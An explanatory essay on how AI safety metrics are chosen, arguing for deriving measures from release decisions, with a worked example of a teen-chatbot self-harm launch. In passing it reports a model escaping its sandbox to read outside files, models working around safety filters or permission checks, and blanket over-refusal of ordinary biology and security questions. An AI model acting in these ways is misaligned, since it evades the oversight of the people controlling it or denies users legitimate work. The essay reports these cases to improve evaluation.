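# AI safety metrics chosen for availability rather than for the decisions they inform

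## Safety metrics and the decisions they could inform

A safety metric is a number reported as evidence of how much harm an AI system may cause or allow. Companies that build large language models publish many such numbers with every release. Some bear on a decision, such as whether to release the model. Others are included because a test already existed or a server was already logging the events, and nobody has said what they would do differently if the number were higher. A reader can finish a long, accurate safety report without learning whether any of its figures affected the release.

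### The numbers and where they appear

Many safety metrics come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different models can take the same test. One small benchmark, catalogued in Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, has 450 prompts. Some only sound dangerous, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process, and the rest resemble them but are unsafe.

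The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra on cyberattack requests designed to get around a model's safeguards, and the model refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that a model declines, so a lower rate is better.

Developers usually publish both rates in a system card, the document released with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is over 200 pages long. The two are the same model, but anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The card reports an over-refusal rate of 0.34% for Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's consumer site, or about one harmless request in 300.

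An incident count is the number of harmful or unintended events recorded while a system was running. Anthropic lists one such event from outside testing of Mythos 5.1, in which the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. For misbehavior inside the company, Anthropic reports a share of responses instead of a count. Its monitors caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses they covered.

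A test is saturated when nearly all current models score close to the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Stanford AIMS Lab lists XSTest as saturated. Tests of dangerous ability also saturate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so a more skilled successor could not score higher.

### Who decides, and what they decide

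The developer has the most choices. It can release a model to everyone, release it with restrictions, hold it back, or train it further. Anthropic at first kept Claude Mythos from the public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about system cards, explained in *Claude Mythos* that anyone with a credit card could otherwise have used the model to find unknown security holes in almost all the world's software.

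In the autumn of 2026, a refusal measure changed what a developer shipped. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological misuse, early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26. With the outer filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in SecureBio's benchmark on evading screening. That refusal rate was clearly too low, even without a precise threshold. Variants with full production safeguards refused the task throughout, so the finding concerned the inner layer of protection, which remains if the filters fail. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request, and released the model on November 17.

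For a business deciding whether to buy a model and where to deploy it, a refusal is often just a task left undone. When outside firms tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safeguards sometimes handed a question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index and blended the older model's answers into the score. Vals AI, a competitor, published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. The first set is more useful to a customer who is happy with the older model's answers, and the second to one who is paying for Fable 5 in particular.

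Regulators decide whether to approve, investigate, restrict or block products. The clearest cases of safety data informing such decisions come from older industries. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe how reports to a US database of adverse vaccine events helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. They also credit active monitoring by the US road-safety agency with the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tires by the early 1980s.

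Finally, researchers choose what to fix, and a headline figure is nearly useless for that decision. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful test requests when called directly, without the consumer site's instructions. This measure is similar to the refusal rate, but it also counts safe redirections. The previous release, Claude Opus 5, scored 96.34%. Researchers can't tell from the gap alone what needs work, but they can from the breakdown. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give closely related practical details.

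Accounts differ on how often decision-makers use published safety scores. Weidinger and colleagues write that developers, buyers and policymakers commonly use fixed benchmarks in release criteria, procurement guidelines and policy debate, even though such benchmarks are poorly suited to those purposes. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those in industry said their companies needed safety evaluations for consequential decisions but relied on adversarial testing, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. One participant saw no clear consequence of a good or bad score, beyond letting a company say "oh, my product is okay." Five interviews can't establish what the industry does. Both accounts could be true, though, because a release announcement can include a benchmark score that didn't influence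 the release.

### Three questions to ask of a metric

A number is a decision-linked metric when someone has stated who will use it, for which choice, and what value would change that choice.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, divides the design of a safety evaluation into deciding what to measure, how to measure it, and what the results mean. The test adds a step before these, which is to identify the decision the measure would inform.

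Suppose a company runs a health assistant, and each week its reviewers read a random 5,000 conversations about medicines and count those in which the assistant recommended more than the maximum safe dose. The head of product safety gets the count on Monday. If it is six or more, she turns off dosage advice until engineers have found the cause; otherwise, she leaves the assistant as it is. The cutoff and sample size are debatable, but it is clear who uses the count, what decision it informs and which values would change that decision. An outsider who learns that last week's count was nine can tell that she should have turned off dosage advice on Monday.

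Suppose a developer announces that its new model has an "overall safety score" of 97.3 out of 100, averaged over a dozen public benchmarks. The intended user might be a customer, a journalist or a regulator. The metric fails because the developer doesn't say what decision it should inform. Nobody has said whether the developer would have held the model back at 94 or at 80, and presumably nobody has asked.

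Averaging safety results into one score hides choices that the decision-maker should make. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that any score combining refusals of harmless requests with failures to refuse harmful ones assumes a mix of safe and unsafe requests and a relative weight for each kind of mistake. Suppose a cautious model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, while a more permissive model refuses 90% and 1%. On a test split evenly between the two kinds of request, both handle 94.5% correctly. If nine requests in ten are harmless, the cautious model drops to 90.9% and the permissive one rises to 98.1%. If nine in ten are harmful, the figures swap. A hospital and a public chat site could reasonably rank the models in opposite orders, and a single published score would suit at most one of them.

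Real metrics often pass part of the test. Anthropic has a threshold, CB-2, for models that could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic uses the evidence to decide whether to declare that a model has crossed it. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the evidence included an exercise in which graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but complained that it was unclear what higher number would have. The complaint is fair, because a reader can't tell whether 30 days would be enough or whether the decision depends on something else.

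Even a stated threshold may not settle a decision. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on conducting an influence campaign, a variant without the usual refusals scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are legitimate, but a developer could give them before running the test, and they would be more convincing then.

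### Inaccurate, invalid, irrelevant

People who call a metric bad may mean that it is inaccurate, invalid or irrelevant, and each problem has a different remedy. An inaccurate metric is a poor estimate of whatever the procedure measures, perhaps because the sample was small or the graders made mistakes. An invalid metric measures something other than the property it is named for. An irrelevant metric may be accurate and valid, but no decision depends on it.

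It is hard to make safety benchmarks accurate. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed had found, while working on a mental-health benchmark, that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, and according to Li and colleagues, the developers of 94% of them disclosed uncertainty about how to label their own test items. Scoring adds further uncertainty. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five benchmarks and found that the choice of scoring procedure changed the safety estimates more than the choice of prompts did, and that the middle of the model ranking was unstable.

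That last finding could be a case of either inaccuracy or invalidity. If two scoring procedures are meant to measure the same property, the spread between their scores is error, and better graders will shrink it. If they are based on different ideas of what "safe" means, more data will not help. This difference is hard to see when metrics share a label. In *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of benchmarks, "safety score" means strict avoidance of leaks in one benchmark, an equally weighted score for personalized safety in another, and a weighted score for medical safety in a third.

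Anthropic's 94.67% figure illustrates the difference. Its margin of 0.73 percentage points either way indicates its accuracy but doesn't reflect how Anthropic graded the answers. Anthropic deliberately graded conservatively, flagging many responses that actively discouraged drug use because they also contained procedural detail. Whether an ordinary reader would say that the remaining 5.33% of answers "facilitated harm" is a question of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property it is named for.

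Irrelevance is the easiest of the three to miss, because nothing looks wrong with the number itself. For example, a biotechnology company might be deciding whether to buy access to Claude Fable 5 for its scientists. Anthropic reports an over-refusal rate of 0.01% for the model when software calls it directly. Even if that figure is accurate and fairly measures how readily the model itself answers sensitive but harmless questions, Anthropic ran the test without the additional safeguards used in production. Vals AI tested the product as sold and reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The company's decision depends on the Vals AI figure, and the 0.01% rate could only mislead it.

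The blocking did matter to a decision at Anthropic. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The 0.01% figure would have given it no reason to do so. Yet the same figure could be what a researcher needs when deciding whether to train the model itself to be less cautious. Nobody can judge whether a number is relevant without knowing which decision it would inform.

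### Cheap numbers, and numbers with other uses

An easily obtained metric can be useful, but it is a mistake to choose a metric for its availability. Any system that blocks requests can count them with little effort, and if someone reviews a sample to see how many were harmless, a developer can use the result to decide whether to loosen its filters. The biology exercise on Mythos 5.2, by contrast, occupied teams of specialists and still left Mowshowitz asking what number would have triggered the threshold. Software engineers have long had methods for deriving a measure from a goal, and sometimes the measure they arrive at is one they already had.

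Some metrics are useful even when they don't inform an immediate decision. The benchmark developers Li and colleagues interviewed hoped their work would track progress and allow comparison across the industry, and one wanted a way to hold companies accountable that was independent of the companies' own model development. Anthropic rated the sandbox escape by Mythos 5.1 as low severity and said it was reporting the incident for transparency. That is a good reason to publish, because an outsider may later notice a pattern across several low-severity incidents that no single one would reveal.

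Readers need to know which kind of number they are looking at, and the headings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) partly help with this. Under biology, OpenAI lists the evaluations it used to assess whether the model had reached its "High" and "Critical" levels of capability, and puts the rest under "Additional informational assessments." From these headings, a reader can tell which results OpenAI treated as evidence for its assessment, but not what score would have changed it.

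## Why the easily obtained numbers get reported

Most evidence on how people choose safety metrics comes from interviews and reviews of published tests. The interviews are few, and the reviews cover tests that researchers publish, which may differ from the ones companies run. Still, both indicate that most published measures come without a threshold for action, and that people deciding whether to deploy a system usually want other evidence as well.

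### Makers and users of benchmarks

Li and colleagues interviewed their five benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers didn't use published benchmarks to evaluate deployed systems, and they often didn't know whether anyone used their own. One had posted his benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but he couldn't tell whether any model developer had adopted it.

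Li and colleagues interviewed a small number of people, recruited mainly through the researchers' professional network and social media posts, and relied solely on their accounts of what happened inside their companies. The participants worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. None listed cyberattacks or biological weapons as a focus, so the interviews provide little evidence about the tests behind the most serious release decisions.

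For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 researchers, product staff and policy analysts who use AI benchmarks, all in the United States, in September 2024. The questions covered AI benchmarks in general, not only safety ones. A low score could stop a deployment, though a high score was not enough to secure one. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project.

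A sharp drop in score from the previous version suggests that something has broken. One research scientist described colleagues tracing such drops to a mistake and working late to swap in another version before release. The old score served as a decision criterion, since a result far enough below it called for action, even if nobody had written that down. But a high score shows only that the model does well on the test, and product teams knew that customers would use the model differently from how it was tested.

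One software developer had never known anyone to launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark. In the transcripts, Hardy and colleagues tagged 10 passages about decisions that rested directly on a benchmark result, 14 about decisions a result influenced and two about decisions a result didn't affect. They counted passages rather than people, so the counts can't show how common each case is.

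The models those interviewees had in mind are long out of date, but the pattern held in at least one recent case, when a low refusal rate led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Later interviews help explain why some tests never influence a safety decision. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, spoke to 10 people at model developers in September 2025. One said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Such tests inform some decisions, but not necessarily the decision about whether a model is safe enough to release.

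Even teams that want to act on a result sometimes can't. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners, most of whom built products on other companies' models. Some teams had collected plenty of evaluation data but couldn't use it to make improvements, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document retrieval system or the model.

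### What the published tests measure

Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% test only for risks their designers had defined in advance, often with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new ways to trigger a familiar kind of failure, and only two look for failures that nobody had foreseen.

In 79% of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, the main or only result is a pass rate, which would count a rude joke and a working bomb recipe as one failure each. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels. About 68% test a single message and reply, although a user can work toward a harmful answer over many messages. Only 38% base their definitions or measures on an outside source, such as a regulation or an established framework. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and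 describe the exact counts as indicative.

A test with these features can still be useful. If a company has just fixed a known weakness, measuring the pass rate on an unchanging set of prompts is a good way to check that the weakness hasn't returned. But a school choosing a chatbot for teenagers would want to know how serious the failures are, whether they appear in long conversations and how often pupils would run into them, and most of these benchmarks couldn't help with that.

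A broader review, *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), found the same lack of guidance on what to do with a result. It collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers, nearly half of them measures of fairness. About 27% came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those came with any discussion of an appropriate threshold. Some criteria were too vague to apply. One was that a good explanation should be sparse, which leaves open how much detail is too much. By contrast, a common rule of thumb for discrimination is precise enough to use. Under that rule, the selection rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group.

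Rismani and colleagues also looked for cases in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model or its training data, to harm that users later experienced, and found none. For instance, one measure in their collection, the HONEST score, is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. It doesn't measure the effect on readers, so a developer who halves the score can't say how much harm that prevented. Their database search stopped at papers from August 2023, so the review is better evidence about the research available to developers than about what developers measure today.

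### Causes, documented and inferred

Low cost is a well-documented reason. Many of the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed said the expense of human graders deterred them from thorough manual testing. Lack of time is another reason. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that outside testers who get a model for three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or adapt old ones. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, which is hardly enough time to design a new test.

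Availability also shapes what people measure outside AI safety. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) describes data scientists who started with the data they had, defined a prediction task around it, and then weighed validity against simplicity and the resources required. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) argue that organizations without their own evaluation staff have to rely on readily available tools, which rarely address the questions they care about most. This is a position paper, so it makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

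The argument that automatic scoring helps explain which numbers get reported is partly inference. Yu and colleagues describe the prompts in current benchmarks as "optimized for ease of measurement," and it is reasonable to suspect that designers favor harms that a program can grade. But Yu and colleagues studied the benchmarks and didn't ask the designers. Companies seem to do much more of the work by hand. According to van der Maden and colleagues, Microsoft teams surveyed by Nahar and colleagues spent about 77% of their effort on manual testing. Automatic scoring also has a drawback that is easy to miss, because the choice of scorer can change a safety estimate substantially. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* concludes that a benchmark's practical value depends less on which benchmark it is than on whether developers report and calibrate details such as the scorer and match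 them to the claim they are making.

Easily obtained numbers are often reported for a documented and good reason, which is that they let people compare models. Researchers, product staff and policy analysts all told Hardy and colleagues that they used benchmarks this way, and a shared test lets everyone know that they are measuring the same thing. But a shared test may not fit the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which one provider praises public benchmarks for their coverage and for easy comparison between models, but acknowledges that few directly target the severe risks of the most advanced models. The provider starts with the risk but still looks for a measure among existing tests, and suggests repurposing some of them. MoleculeNet, for example, could be adapted to check whether a model can generate toxic compounds.

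Safety researchers may also have carried over habits from capability benchmarks, although this is largely inference. In the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a standard evaluation for speech recognition, which let researchers check their progress far more often. Standard evaluations suit speech recognition because the share of words a system gets wrong is close to what its users care about, and a lower share is clearly better. They also suit academic careers, and one team leader told Hardy and colleagues that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published.

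A policy researcher in the same interviews explained that informing policy requires knowing what a model can do in absolute terms, not just whether it beats another model. If every model on a leaderboard is too dangerous to release, the ranking doesn't help. Safety benchmarks often still use a fixed test set and a single score. Habit or the wish for comparability could explain this, but no one has established how much each contributes.

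There is good evidence that publicity influences what companies report, though most of it is testimony. A participant in Li and colleagues' study thought that companies often develop and promote safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign. A venture capitalist told Hardy and colleagues that public benchmarking had become "like propaganda." Reuel and colleagues looked instead at what companies disclosed, scoring 186 reports that developers had released with their models on how they covered seven kinds of social impact. On average, sensitive content such as hate speech and violence got the most consistent coverage. Interviewees said this was because it is easier to define and measure than most other social impacts, and because companies worry about the damage it could do to their reputations.

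Reporting on environmental impact shows that availability can't be the whole explanation. Developers once reported energy use and emissions in some detail, but their reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One interviewee said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Fear of embarrassment apparently leads companies both to test for offensive output and to omit figures they could easily provide. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, see a similar mixture of motives in red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Drawing more on earlier research than on their own interviews, they argue that red teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, that matter for compliance or that have caused public controversy.

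Finally, benchmark designers seldom hear from the people who use their scores. The developer who had posted his benchmark on Hugging Face had planned to maintain it, but he lost the incentive when he saw no sign that anyone had adopted it. Only one of the five participants regularly updated a benchmark after publication. It seems reasonable to infer that designers who don't hear from users can't learn which score would change a user's decision. Users have to work that out themselves. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners who test AI systems for problems such as stereotyping. One said that after running a test "you end up with a number" and must then decide at what point it becomes a problem.

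### The tests that stay private

Published numbers may be a poor guide to how companies make decisions. One of Li and colleagues' participants described internal safety testing as a constantly adapting ecosystem, whereas most of the published benchmarks in the study had not changed. Many of the practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed had built their own tests, often from company data, because public ones didn't match their products. One needed scenarios from the workplace rather than from casual chat. A research scientist in Hardy and colleagues' study had ruled out public safety benchmarks because his company defined safety by its own policy.

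Companies also have a good reason to keep such tests private. Once a prompt is public, developers may train on it, deliberately or not, and a good score is then weak evidence. One engineer told Hardy and colleagues that his team kept its datasets private and made sure that model providers wouldn't train on them. A company may therefore be least willing to release the tests best suited to its decisions, but it can report a public benchmark score without revealing its private tests. A company that decided on strong private evidence and one that barely tested its model could publish similar tables. A developer could keep the prompts private and still publish the result, the threshold and the decision that depended on it.

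Private testing may be poor too. Outsiders rarely get to examine it, and some teams evaluating their own products couldn't act on their own data. Choosing measures because they are practical to use can also create blind spots. Some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees gave low priority to measuring harms that they had no clear way to reduce. That is understandable when time is short, but a harm without a known fix may still be a reason not to release a product.

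At one AI startup in the same study, managers preferred to test models as they would other software, with a small set of cases that a system must pass before deployment. They knew what decision they had to make and what rule they would use, but they didn't yet have the test. Public benchmarks are large, and it was unclear how to get from one to "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything."

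## Deriving a metric from a decision

Software engineers have had a method for getting from a decision to a measure since the late 1970s. Victor Basili and David Weiss were studying changes and defects in flight software at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and had to decide which of the many possible measures were worth collecting. They started from goals, broke each goal into questions, and chose measures to answer them. Dieter Rombach later helped extend the method, called Goal Question Metric (GQM). In his foreword to van Solingen and Berghout's *The Goal/Question/Metric Method* (1999), Basili recalls that laying out goals and measures together also showed which ones were missing and where one measure could replace another. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted guidance on AI evaluation that also begins with the objective.

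Suppose a company's chatbot offers users under 18 only homework help. The company is considering an open-ended mode in which teenagers could talk about anything, and some of them would say they were thinking of hurting themselves. A launch manager has to decide whether to release the new mode. Her dashboard shows the model's refusal rate on a public benchmark, the average user rating, and the number of messages that trigger a self-harm filter. She can't tell from any of these figures whether to launch.

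### Goals and questions

A GQM goal has five parts: an object, a purpose, a quality focus, a viewpoint and an environment. As the person deciding on the launch (viewpoint), the launch manager wants to evaluate (purpose) the chatbot's replies to teenagers who disclose a risk of self-harm (object) by how often they are inadequate (quality focus) in the open-ended mode with its usual safeguards on (environment).

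Each part rules out measures that would otherwise look reasonable. The viewpoint can change what a word means. In *An Operational Process for Goal-Driven Definition of Measures*, Briand, Morasca and Basili (2002) give the example of reliability, which may mean the average time before a failure to a user and the number of faults found in a given period to a tester. In the chatbot company, engineers would want to know which wordings lead to bad replies, while the launch manager needs to know how many teenagers would get one. The environment matters too, because if engineers tested the model without its filters, as Anthropic did for its 0.01% over-refusal rate, they would be measuring a version that teenagers won't use.

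Next, the launch manager needs to know how many conversations a month would include a disclosure of self-harm risk, and how often the chatbot's reply would be inadequate. A count of such conversations answers the first question, and the share of replies that clinicians grade as inadequate answers the second. The self-harm filter on her dashboard may help with the first. The average user rating is easy to get but helps with neither, so she can ignore it.

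One measure can help answer several questions. Queen Mary University of London's *Measurement Frameworks and Standards* (1999) reproduces AT&T's plan for assessing its code inspections, in which engineers read each other's programs to look for faults. The plan has three goals, seven questions and nine measures. The average inspection rate helps answer four of the questions, including how effective the inspections are and whether staff followed the procedure.

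A GQM plan should also set out, before any data arrive, how people will interpret the answers, because this makes a bad result harder to explain away. *Bridging the Gap between Business Strategy and Software Development* (Basili, 2007) describes an organization trying out a new way of testing its software. The organization divides the number of faults it finds during testing by the number it finds afterward, and compares this ratio with that of past projects. A higher ratio means that the new method is doing better than the old one. If the ratio is lower, the organization first checks whether the testers followed the method and understood the subject matter. It should conclude that the method is poor for that kind of project only if they did both.

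### From counts to a launch decision

An international standard, numbered 15939, has a more detailed vocabulary for the steps between a count and a decision. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), measurement "should lead to action and not be employed purely to accumulate data." The standard prescribes no particular measures, and although its authors wrote it for systems and software, they note that people can apply it elsewhere. Practical Software Measurement's *Measurement Information Model*, a chapter from a 2001 handbook for software managers, explains an earlier version of the same terms. Applied to the teenage launch, they look like this:

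| Term | Meaning | In the teenage launch |
|---|---|---|
| Information need | What the decision-maker must know in order to choose | How many inadequate replies a month the chatbot would give to teenagers who disclose a risk of self-harm |
| Measurable concept | An idea of what to measure to meet that need | The total depends on how often teenagers disclose a risk and how often the chatbot replies badly |
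| Attribute | A property that people or machines can distinguish | Whether a conversation contains a disclosure; whether the reply is adequate |
| Base measure | A measure of one attribute by one stated method | 24 inadequate replies in 2,000 test conversations; 50,000 such conversations a month |
| Derived measure | A calculation from two or more other measures | 1.2% of replies inadequate; about 600 a month |
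| Indicator | A measure combined with a decision criterion, as the decision-maker sees it | Perhaps 800 a month, against a limit of 500 |
| Decision criterion | A threshold, target or limit that calls for action or further investigation | Launch only if the upper bound is 500 or lower |

The numbers come from a test and a trial. Youth counselors write 2,000 test conversations in which a teenager discloses a risk of self-harm, and clinicians grade the chatbot's replies against written criteria. They find 24 inadequate replies, or 1.2%. Another 2,000 conversations would have produced a slightly different count, so the launch manager also wants to know how high the true rate could plausibly be. The standard error is the square root of 0.012 × 0.988 / 2,000, or about 0.24 percentage points. Adding 1.645 standard errors to 1.2% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 1.6%. If the company repeated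 the whole test many times, a bound calculated this way would lie above the true rate about 95% of the time. (A stricter calculation puts the bound nearer 1.7%, which doesn't change the decision.)

The company expects 50,000 such conversations a month, based on a small supervised trial. At 1.2%, the chatbot would give about 600 inadequate replies a month, and at 1.6% it would give 800. Before the test, the launch manager and the company's clinical advisers had agreed on a limit of 500 at the upper bound. Choosing a limit is a separate problem, but both figures exceed this one, so the launch waits. The chatbot would have met the limit with at most 13 inadequate replies in the test.

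Suppose the company had reported only that the chatbot was "98.8% safe." Many readers would have assumed that the percentage covered all conversations, when it covers only those in which a teenager is at risk. They wouldn't have known how many such conversations to expect, and the decision depends on that number. With 5,000 a month instead of 50,000, the same 98.8% would mean about 60 inadequate replies, or perhaps 80, and the launch could go ahead. Readers also wouldn't have known the size of the test. Three inadequate replies in 250 would also give 98.8%, but would leave much more doubt about the true rate. Nobody outside the company would have known that there was a limit or that the chatbot had failed to meet it.

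The full calculation also suggests a next step that the percentage alone would not. If the company opened the mode to half its teenage users, it could expect about 25,000 of these conversations a month and an upper bound of 400 inadequate replies, which is within the limit. It could then work on the replies before admitting everyone else.

Practical Software Measurement advises organizations to standardize their base measures and keep their indicators flexible. Base measures describe things that change little, such as conversations and replies, whereas decision-makers' needs change often and vary between people. The launch manager's indicator doesn't help an engineer, who needs the 24 failures sorted by what the teenager wrote. A regulator in a country where the company expects 3,000 such conversations a month would want a different total and perhaps a different limit. The engineer and the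 regulator can both use the graded conversations from the original test, as long as the company kept them and graded them all the same way.

Developers who publish only an overall safety score leave out the base measures a school or a regulator would need to build its own indicator. If a developer published how many conversations it tested, how it graded them and how many of each kind failed, readers could combine those counts with their own exposure to each kind of conversation and set their own limits.

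The same chapter warns that wishful thinking can inflate the figures when, for example, programmers report how complete their own work is. Counting only the parts that meet explicit criteria for being finished is more reliable. Wishful thinking could also sway the team that built the open-ended mode, so the launch manager shouldn't let that team decide which replies are adequate.

### The hypothesis behind the measure

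Even a careful calculation may not tell the launch manager whether teenagers come to harm, which is what she cares about. She has measured whether clinicians approve of a written reply, and she is assuming that replies they approve of are less likely to lead to harm.

Every plan of this kind rests on such assumptions, and people tend to leave them unstated. *GQM+Strategies* (Basili, Heidrich and colleagues, 2007) extended GQM partly to make them explicit. The original method didn't link measurement goals to the organization's larger aims, so the extension added a record of each aim, the strategy for reaching it and the assumptions behind the strategy. In an example from Basili's talk, a company wants 10% fewer complaints about a product and assumes that 20% fewer customer-visible defects will achieve this. If customers are mostly annoyed about the price, the testers could meet their target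 without reducing complaints.

Briand and colleagues stated the assumption as a hypothesis and tested it. In their procedure, researchers start with the outcome that matters and a property thought to influence it, define a measure of each, and check whether the two are related in real data. In three NASA software systems, they expected that the more a part of a program depended on other parts, the more likely it was to contain a fault. The data supported this in two of the three. But neither of their two measures of dependence alone accounted for more than about 15% of the variation in which parts had faults. Coding mistakes made later in the project presumably mattered too, so these measures would have given a manager judging a design real but limited information.

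They also expected larger designs to have more faults, as much earlier research suggested, but found no evidence of this. They recommend considering four other explanations before giving up on a hypothesis: the measure may capture the property badly, the sample may be too small, the relationship may have a different shape from the one assumed, or another factor may be masking it. They ruled out all four and concluded that size didn't help predict faults in those systems. When another plausible hypothesis failed in a project to specify control software for hydroelectric plants, they couldn't rule out that the sample was too small, because the specification had only 33 parts.

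The launch manager might hypothesize that teenagers who get an adequate reply are more likely to seek help than those who get an inadequate one. The company couldn't ethically give some of them bad replies on purpose, but after a supervised trial it could ask volunteers whether they had contacted a counselor or told an adult, then compare those who got adequate replies with those who didn't. At a failure rate of 1.2%, a trial with 1,000 disclosures would include only about 12 inadequate replies, so finding no difference would prove very little. The clinicians' criteria might also leave out something that matters to teenagers, such as whether the reply sounds scripted. The company may have to decide whether to launch without testing the hypothesis. If so, it should state next to the number that the hypothesis is untested.

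Developers of AI systems face the same problem when they use one language model to grade another. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) examines a clinical system in which a model scores comparisons of risk assessments, and considers whether its scores could lead to patient harm. The scores depend partly on vaguely defined judgments, such as how specific an assessment is. A risk that nobody identified gets no specificity score, though it may be the most dangerous kind. The paper also warns that in a weighted basket of measures, a soft measure can dilute one that relates directly to harm, and calls for evidence to justify the weights.

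### Disputed goals, surprises and cheap data

The procedure assumes that someone can state the goal, but the people involved often disagree about it. Suppose that in 12 of the 24 inadequate replies, the chatbot gave the number of a helpline and ended the conversation. The clinical advisers think this abandons a teenager who has just asked for help, while the product team thinks it is exactly what a chatbot should do. If those replies count as adequate, the failure rate falls to 0.6%, the upper bound falls to about 440 a month, and the company can launch.

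GQM can't settle that argument, but it can lead people to have it earlier. According to *Linking Software Development and Business Strategy Through Measurement* (2013), the main benefit of writing down goals at every level of an organization is that people can see how the goals relate and where they conflict. The company should argue about helplines before anyone grades a reply. Once the replies are graded, everyone will know which definition allows the launch, and the product team's view will look like an excuse even if it is right. If the two sides still can't agree, the launch manager can ask for both totals and say in advance which one the launch will depend on.

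A more serious difficulty is that a measure derived from one question misses problems the question didn't anticipate. While grading replies about self-harm, a clinician might notice that the chatbot often promises to keep the conversation secret, or encourages a lonely teenager to come back to it every night. The launch manager didn't ask about either, so neither would affect her total. The more closely the graders followed the plan, the less likely they would be to report these problems. Nearly all the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed have the same weakness.

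Olsson and Runeson proposed keeping the goal but following the sequence less strictly. After each GQM study, researchers check whether their data answers more questions than they planned. Those extra questions become the goal of the next study. At the chatbot company, graders could have a space to note anything that worried them, and the launch manager could read their comments before deciding what to measure in the next round. She should still apply the original limit to the original count.

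The third objection is cost. The company already has its filter logs, while the clinicians' grading will be slow and expensive. Some researchers have argued for starting with the data, for this and other reasons. *Practitioner-Based Measurement*, by Parkinson, Hierons and colleagues, describes a method that reverses GQM by starting with measures and ending with goals. Its supporters want measurement to help the people doing the work, not only their managers. In their comparison, starting from goals makes the purpose clear but can produce too many measures and make staff suspicious. Starting from measures can keep the set small and encourage commitment, but the results may be hard to connect to anything the organization values.

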